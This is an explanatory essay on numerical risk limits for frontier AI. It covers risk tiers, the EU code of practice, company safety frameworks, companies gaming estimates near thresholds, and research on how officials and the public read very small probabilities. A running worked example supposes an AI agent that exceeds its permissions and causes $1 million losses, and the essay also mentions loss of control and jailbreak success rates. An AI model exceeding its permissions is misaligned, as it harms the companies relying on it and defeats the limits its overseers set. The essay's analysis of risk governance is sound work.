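Many industries use two limits. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. Critics call this rule vague. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than ten times the benefit, the company in the monitoring example would have to buy the safeguard at any probability above 1 in 5,000.

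This arrangement works well with bands, because the middle region is two factor-of-ten bands wide and an assessor only has to place a risk in one of the regions. Each limit also has to match the range of hazards it covers. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two hazards would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

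### Risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm. The tiers might be called "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Developers would decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires, and would classify a system repeatedly, from before its main training until after its release.

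In their example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. An assessor couldn't apply these tiers with factor-of-ten bands, because 85% and 95% are in the same band, and so are 1% and 5% if boundary values go in the higher band. The limits are also odd if they are meant to cap expected harm, since moving from 85% to 95% raises it by only 12%. The percentages are only illustrations, but they show that a designer has to choose the tiers and the bands together.

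Caputo and colleagues make an exception for risks whose estimates have "unacceptably large error bars". For these, assessors would describe a set of harmful scenarios and place a system in the top tier if a scenario fully came true, or in a lower tier if only part of it did. If assessors couldn't use scenarios either, they would base the tier on the system's capabilities. Caputo and colleagues expect numbers to work best for cyberattacks, where incident reports provide a baseline and minor harms will probably come before major ones. They consider the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate, and harm to fundamental rights perhaps impossible to express in numbers.

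The exception is reasonable, but it would apply to some of the worst risks, and a company could escape a numerical limit by calling its own estimate too uncertain. A regulator could prevent this by allowing the exception only when the 90% range covers more than two tiers, and by placing the system in the highest of those tiers until better evidence arrives. This would give the company a reason to reduce the uncertainty.

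### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. They may give the result in any adequate format, such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, with or without numbers. A risk band paired with a severity band is therefore acceptable, and so is the single word "moderate".

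The rules for tiers are stricter. Companies must define them by what a model can do, though they may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company could therefore call a risk "moderate", set its tiers by hacking ability and never compare a probability with a limit. It would still have to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which is hard without some idea of the probability.

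Companies must also include a safety margin. The code requires it to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a size. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that didn't bring out its full abilities, and people getting around safeguards. It also has to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This last requirement will be much easier to meet for companies that use numbers, because nobody can calculate how often a rating of "moderate" was right.

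If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has taken measures that make the risk acceptable. If it proceeds, it must send the EU's AI Office its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. For the cyberattack, one such condition could be that more than 1% of test attacks succeed.

### How far companies state limits in numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policies of 12 companies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as probability times severity. Every company scored below 25% for defining its tolerance. A few gave numbers for severity. For misuse, xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind set no explicit acceptance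 criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

A limit needs a probability as well as a severity. Any widely used model has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths, so a company that accepted no chance at all could never release one. The evaluation covered only written commitments, and some companies may use probabilities internally, but outsiders can't hold a company to a number it hasn't published.

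OpenAI's policies limit risk with adjectives instead of numbers. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". To meet Californian and European rules, it has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. There, OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological ones, and from loss of control. But the tiers describe capabilities, and the remaining risk only has to stay within "acceptable levels", a phrase as unhelpful to readers as Anthropic's "very low" and "low".

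OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's summary of its November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, but no probability limit.

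Companies could more easily start with numerical limits on their safeguards. The evaluation suggests requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) succeed. No company had set such a limit. Testers could check it with 300 independent, realistic attempts. If none succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 1%.

### What goes wrong at a boundary

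A company with a numerical limit gains a great deal from an estimate just below it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an assessor multiplies four guessed factors to get 1.2 in 1,000. Lowering each factor by 5% brings the product to 0.98 in 1,000. The model now passes, and nobody could show that any of the four changes was wrong.

A company can get the same result without anyone changing a guess. Suppose the true risk is 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, and consultants' estimates typically miss by a factor of three in either direction. Each consultant then has a 26% chance of estimating below the limit. If the company hires five honest consultants who work independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one will do so, and the company can publish only that estimate.

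Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, because risk estimation is uncertain and subjective enough that companies can make the result they want look plausible. Capability thresholds similarly tempt companies to test a model less thoroughly.

Boundaries also distort decisions about safeguards. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a company at 1.02 may have to delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while one at 0.98 can go ahead, though nobody can tell the two risks apart. Once below the limit, a company gets no credit for further improvement, even though cutting the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.9 to 0.2 in 1,000 would save $7 million a year on average.

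A regulator who collects many estimates can look for signs of manipulation. If 20 estimates were between 0.8 and 1 in 1,000 and only four were between 1 and 1.25 in 1,000, chance would probably not explain the difference, because the two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic scale. But honest companies also cause such clusters when they add safeguards until they meet the limit. The regulator would have to check whether each estimate fell because of a new safeguard or because someone revised a guess.

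### Margins, outside review and rules fixed in advance

A safety margin makes it harder to pass a risk limit by luck or selection. When the typical error is a factor of three, an assessor who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 needs a best guess of about 1 in 6,000 or lower. If the company with five consultants had to meet that stricter limit, its chance of getting at least one low enough estimate would drop from 78% to about 6%.

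Companies could respond by understating their uncertainty. If a company claimed an error of only a factor of two, the required best guess would rise to about 1 in 3,100. The regulator should therefore set the margin, using the accuracy of past estimates where records exist. A simpler rule is to assign the higher band unless the evidence excludes it. OpenAI follows a version of this rule for capabilities, and writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

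Outside reviewers help if the company can't choose among their answers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves or require companies to use more, and more varied, outside assessors. They also suggest giving each step of a scenario to different people. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea and another how much it helps with obtaining the material. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate toward a particular number. Someone still has to check that the assessors have the same kind of attack in mind.

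Before it sees any results, the company should also write down rules for who will make the estimates, which tests count, how to combine the answers and what would put the model in the higher band. It should publish every estimate it commissioned and explain any departure from the rules. Koessler and colleagues point out that fixing the limit in advance isn't enough. A fixed limit stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but increases the temptation to lower the estimate.

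Regulators can also reduce what a company gains by moving its estimate across a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a threshold could lead to more testing or a report to the board or the regulator, instead of an automatic ban. For example, a regulator could require outside tests above 1 in 10,000, its own approval above 1 in 1,000 and a halt above 1 in 100. A small change in the estimate would then usually have a smaller effect, though the company would have three thresholds to watch instead of one.

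### Questions to ask about someone else's estimate

1. At what probability would the decision change, and is the whole band on one side of it?
2. Do the estimate and the limit cover the same event, exposure unit, period and safeguards?
3. What are the best guess, the mean and the range behind the band?
4. Which factor, if it were wrong by a factor of three, would move the risk across the limit, and what evidence supports it?
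5. How likely is the harm if the main safety argument is mistaken?
6. Who made the estimate, who paid for it, and did they know the limit beforehand?
7. What other estimates did the company receive, and how did this one change between drafts?
8. What observation would make the assessor choose a higher band, and is anyone looking for it?

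## How officials and the public read very small probabilities

People's estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on the format of the question. In surveys linked to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" beside a list of other events, many of them rare.

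### The extinction surveys

The first survey had 912 respondents, all college graduates. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says they came largely from the UK and the US. The institute drew the follow-up from the same sample, so differences between respondents probably don't explain the gap. The follow-up listed ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

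| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both answers drop by six bands on a factor-of-ten scale. By comparison, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament differed by only a factor of eight on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

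It is unclear whether either figure reflects what the respondents believed. The lower one implies that extinction from any cause is less likely than a given newborn becoming president. It is also less than a tenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, about 1 in a million per century. The higher one may arise partly because small numbers are awkward to write as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may put 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero and sounds small.

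### What changed the answers

The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, and either could have affected the answers. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where the chances are substantial, and "1 in X" in lotteries, where they are tiny. The examples might have improved the answers by teaching respondents how unlikely rare events are, or they might have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards the numbers people had just read. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the 1 in 10 million for the newborn, which may be a sign of anchoring, but respondents could also have judged the two events about equally unlikely.

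A survey could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to one of six groups. Half would answer in percentages and half as "1 in X". Within each half, a third would see examples of rare events, a third would see examples of common events such as dice rolls, and a third would see no examples. If people who saw common events gave higher probabilities, that would suggest anchoring.

In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) report three experiments in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants first saw a risk ladder, which lists other hazards with their probabilities, or a few comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparisons weakened that effect. But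 comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates of more common events less.

Both the format and the examples probably lowered the extinction estimates, though these experiments can't show how much of the 750,000-fold gap each explains. Persoskie and Downs also found no evidence that comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. This is a reason to doubt that the lower extinction figure reflects people's beliefs more accurately.

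Health researchers had already seen people give inflated answers for rare events. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested a scale designed to reduce this inflation by enlarging the range from 0% to 1%.

Nobody knows how much the format affects experts. One of the institute's staff expected it to affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 750, enough to change almost any conclusion about the experts' estimates.

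Question wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In the survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers gave the year by which an event would have a given chance of having happened, such as 50%, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, such as 25. The two questions are about the same belief, but the answers differed systematically on every forecast, and the survey team averaged them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a later survey in the same series, in which half the respondents again received each version.

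### Consequences for polls and for scales with examples

A headline reporting that the public sees a 2% chance of extinction from AI is no better supported than one reporting 1 in 30 million. The relative size of the risks differed less between the surveys. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage survey and 50% in the other survey. These figures are rough because they are ratios of medians, but they suggest that people can rank risks more consistently than they can put numbers on them.

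Changes in people's estimates over time may also be more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, if the question stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that asked, before and after the event, "What probability do you put on" AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A shift in the answers would be some evidence of the event's effect even if the wording inflated both sets, although people who remember their first answer may stay close to it.

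The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cites the 750,000-fold gap as a warning about the institute's newer survey of AI experts. A co-author of the survey's report replied that the gap reflects a specific problem with measuring low probabilities, which is different from the general effect of how a question describes its subject, and that the new panel would include tests of both. The distinction is fair, but the measurement problem may still apply to extinction risk, where the probabilities may well be low.

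Pollsters can give each format to a random half of the sample and publish both medians. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader's comment on the institute's plans, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. It also proposes reading people's answers back to them. Someone who gave 1% for all biological risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise. These ideas need testing too, since a list of bands also gives people anchors.

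Reference examples, such as the dice and poker hands that Wisakanto and colleagues use, may stop assessors from wildly overestimating rare events, but the answers will still depend on the scale's format. An assessor should write down an estimate before looking at the examples, then record whether seeing them changed it. If most assessors move their estimates towards the nearest example, the estimates probably come from the scale rather than the assessors' own judgment.

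### "1 in X" and neglected denominators

The format of a probability affects how well people understand it. In the "1 in X" format, a larger X means a smaller risk. David Grimes and Gillian Snively (1999) asked 633 women which of two diseases was more common. When the rates were written as 1 in 112 and 1 in 384, 56% answered correctly, compared with 73% when the same rates were written as 8.9 and 2.6 per 1,000.

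Stefania Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that a risk of "1 in 12" seemed more likely and more worrying to people than the equal risk of "10 in 120". Psychologists call this the "1-in-X effect". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues (2014) then ran five replications, and three found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled their results with the original ones, for 1,131 people in all, they found a clear effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which was smaller than first reported.

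Denominator neglect has the opposite effect. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people judged a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people to be more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, which is nearly twice as deadly. They seem to have focused on the number of victims and given too little weight to the size of the group. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) likewise reports that a frequency usually seems less risky than an equal one with a larger first number, and that percentages usually seem less risky than frequencies.

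If people focus on the numerator and neglect the denominator, "10 in 120" should feel worse than "1 in 12", but Pighin and colleagues found the opposite. The reaction may depend on which number catches the reader's attention. *From group diffusion to ratio bias* (Price and Matthews, 2009) confirmed that people think themselves safer when more people face the same threat, even when told the probability. The paper links this effect to denominator neglect by how prominent each number is. A writer therefore can't easily predict whether an unfamiliar fraction will alarm or reassure people, but can at least keep the denominator the same throughout a comparison.

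### Logarithmic graphs

Risks that differ by orders of magnitude are also hard to read from a graph, because they need a logarithmic axis, which even scientists misread. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes. Third- and fourth-year engineering students also had significant difficulty, especially with labels such as 10⁻⁴.

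The public does no better. Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% of those who saw a linear scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one. The scale also affected which policies people preferred, though Semra Sevi and colleagues (2020) found no effect on support for confinement measures in Canada.

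A chart that has to show both 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 needs a logarithmic axis. The researchers who surveyed the ecologists recommend labeling the axis with ordinary values, such as "1 in 10,000" rather than "−4". Unevenly spaced tick marks between the labels also helped the engineering students.

### Labels on a risk matrix

A risk matrix with logarithmic bands has the same weakness, and most matrices hide it by numbering the bands 1 to 5. In two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, Sutherland and colleagues tested whether a better design would help. Each participant saw one or two hypothetical flood risks on the scale from the National Risk Register. They answered some easy questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones, such as which of two safety measures had reduced a risk more.

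The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared three matrices with a short paragraph of text. One matrix had rectangular cells, one had square cells, and a "logarithmic" one had cells that grew larger towards the top right. Average scores on the harder questions ran from 7.2 to 7.75 out of 18. Only people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who read the text, by about half a question.

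The second experiment, with 1,273 people, dropped the square cells and varied the labels. Half the participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of each level was in a separate key or on the matrix (in the sentences, for the text version). The table gives the average scores out of 18.

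| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The growing labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The reported effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the choice between matrix and text. Part of the gain was automatic, because people could answer the "how many times more likely" questions straight from the labels. Without those questions, Cohen's f was still 0.34.

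The labels affected how well people did far more than whether they saw a matrix or text. People who read plain text with growing labels and a separate key did much better than people who had a matrix numbered 1 to 5. Putting the explanation in the matrix or text itself, instead of in a separate key, seemed to help with the matrices but hurt with the text, probably because it made the sentences long and dense.

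The growing labels slightly lowered scores on the easy questions, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. More participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels (42%) than the growing labels (35%), though those who had used the growing labels throughout the survey liked both about equally. Participants slightly favoured reducing a flood's impact over reducing its likelihood, whichever design they saw.

Even with the better labels, people got only 58% of the harder questions right. Most participants had little or no experience with matrices, and experienced users may react differently. In the first experiment, the design made no significant difference to participants who had used a matrix before. Many estimates of catastrophic risk are below 0.2%, but the scale put everything under that level into a single band, so the experiments couldn't show whether better labels help people compare risks that small.

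For factor-of-ten bands, the equivalent labels would be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. This extrapolates from steps of five, but the benefit should carry over because readers would still not have to remember that each step multiplies the risk. Labels that count something are probably better still. In the scale for AI agents that exceed their permissions, "5 to 50 companies in 5,000" could replace "band 3". This label would also be harder to mistake for an exact measurement, which Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge is a danger with figures such as 625.

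### Numbers in front of national security officials

Intelligence agencies have often defended using vague words for probabilities by arguing that numbers would make guesses look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) calls this the "illusions of rigor" argument and derives three predictions from it. If the argument is right, officials who are given numbers should be more willing to approve risky actions, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, and be less inclined to wait for more information.

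The first experiment tested these predictions on 407 officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 1,458 people recruited online. They read about fictional decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they supported waiting.

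| Group | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants, three scenarios | −0.45 |

All three predictions were wrong. Numbers made people more cautious or made no clear difference, and the drop in support was largest when the odds were middling rather than bad. Support for waiting also rose. Among the 199 officials, it went from 3.1 with words to 4.1 with numbers.

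This is good evidence against the claim that any number will make officials reckless. But the caution may come from what the words suggested rather than from the numbers themselves. An official who took "likely" to mean 75% would be keener on the raid than one who read "65%". Friedman and colleagues also point out that more caution isn't always better, because waiting can lead to deaths too.

The experiment is a weaker guide to AI risk reports. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were there ranged from 50% to 80%. Most people have some feel for numbers in that range, but an official who reads "1 in 10,000" may react quite differently. The study also compared words with round numbers, so it doesn't show whether "3.7%" misleads officials more than "between 1% and 10%", which is the claim that matters for risk bands.

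A second experiment was less favourable to numbers. The 208 officials and 1,561 online participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Half used percentages and half chose from seven phrases. To score both groups fairly, the researchers converted every answer to one of seven values per question. People who used percentages were more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at the task. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure will start at 100% and come down only to 95%, while "very likely" also covers 80%.

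The same habit could be dangerous at the other end of the scale. An assessor who is nearly sure that an AI system is safe might start at zero and stop at 0.1%, when the evidence supports only "below 5%". Choosing a band might reduce this error, as the phrases did, but the bottom band would have to be wide enough. Nobody in this experiment used factor-of-ten bands.

Training may reduce overconfidence. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. An AI developer could give every assessor that much training and check whether it had worked by asking a few questions with known answers.

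### One estimate in five formats

Suppose a developer estimates that its AI agent has a 3-in-10,000 chance per company per year of exceeding its permissions and causing a $1 million loss, and that a rival's agent has a 4-in-1,000 chance. The estimated risk from the rival's agent is about 13 times as high.

| Format | Developer's agent | Rival's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power of ten | 10^−3.5 | 10^−2.4 |
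| Percentage | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| 1 in X | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 250 |
| Constant denominator | 3 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 |
| Calman and Royston's scale | 6.5 | 7.6 |

The last row comes from *Risk language and dialects* (Calman and Royston, 1997), which proposes a scale for medical risks similar to the Richter scale. Certainty scores 10, and each factor of ten takes off one point, so 1 in 100 scores 8 and 1 in a million scores 4. A score of 0 means 1 in 10 billion, a risk that would probably affect nobody on Earth. The paper also gives two comparisons to help readers. The first uses communities, so 1 in 100 means about one person in a street and 1 in 10,000 means about one in a small town. The second is the chance of randomly picking the one marked stick from a line of metre-long sticks laid end to end. For 1 in 1,000 the line would be a kilometre long, and for 1 in a million it would stretch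 from London to the far north of Scotland.

Calman and Royston said the scale needed testing, and Sutherland's results suggest the score would work badly on its own. A reader who sees scores of 6.5 and 7.6 will probably think the two agents pose fairly similar risks, just as people misjudged bands numbered 1 to 5. Powers of ten have the same fault and also use negative exponents, so scores and powers of ten are best kept for specialists' calculations.

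A constant denominator is the best supported choice for comparing risks. Readers can easily compare "3 in 10,000" with "40 in 10,000" because the larger number is the larger risk, and neither needs a decimal point. A constant denominator also suits bands, because "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" becomes "1 to 10 in 10,000". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, and favours frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%. It also suggests giving more than one format, since each can bias readers in a different way. Words can accompany the numbers, but *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a study of 1,202 people, found that words shouldn't be used alone.

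The developer could therefore write: "If 10,000 companies used this agent for a year, we would expect about 3 of them (0.03%) to lose at least $1 million in this way. The true number could plausibly be from below 1 to about 30." The range extends one order of magnitude either side of the estimate, the uncertainty assumed earlier for this agent.

Using the same denominator for every risk becomes clumsy when the risks differ greatly. A chart running from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million would have to show 1 in 10 as "100,000 in a million", and large numerators may look alarming. It is probably better to split such a chart into two, each with its own denominator.

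Frequencies such as "one person in 1,000" also fail for a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once, because they describe harm to only some people. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction means that either everybody dies or nobody does. The community picture fails for the same reason, but the line of sticks still works because it represents only the chance. None of the studies above tested how to explain such a risk to readers. Until one does, a report should give the risk as both a percentage and "1 in X", because people in the extinction surveys used the two formats so differently.
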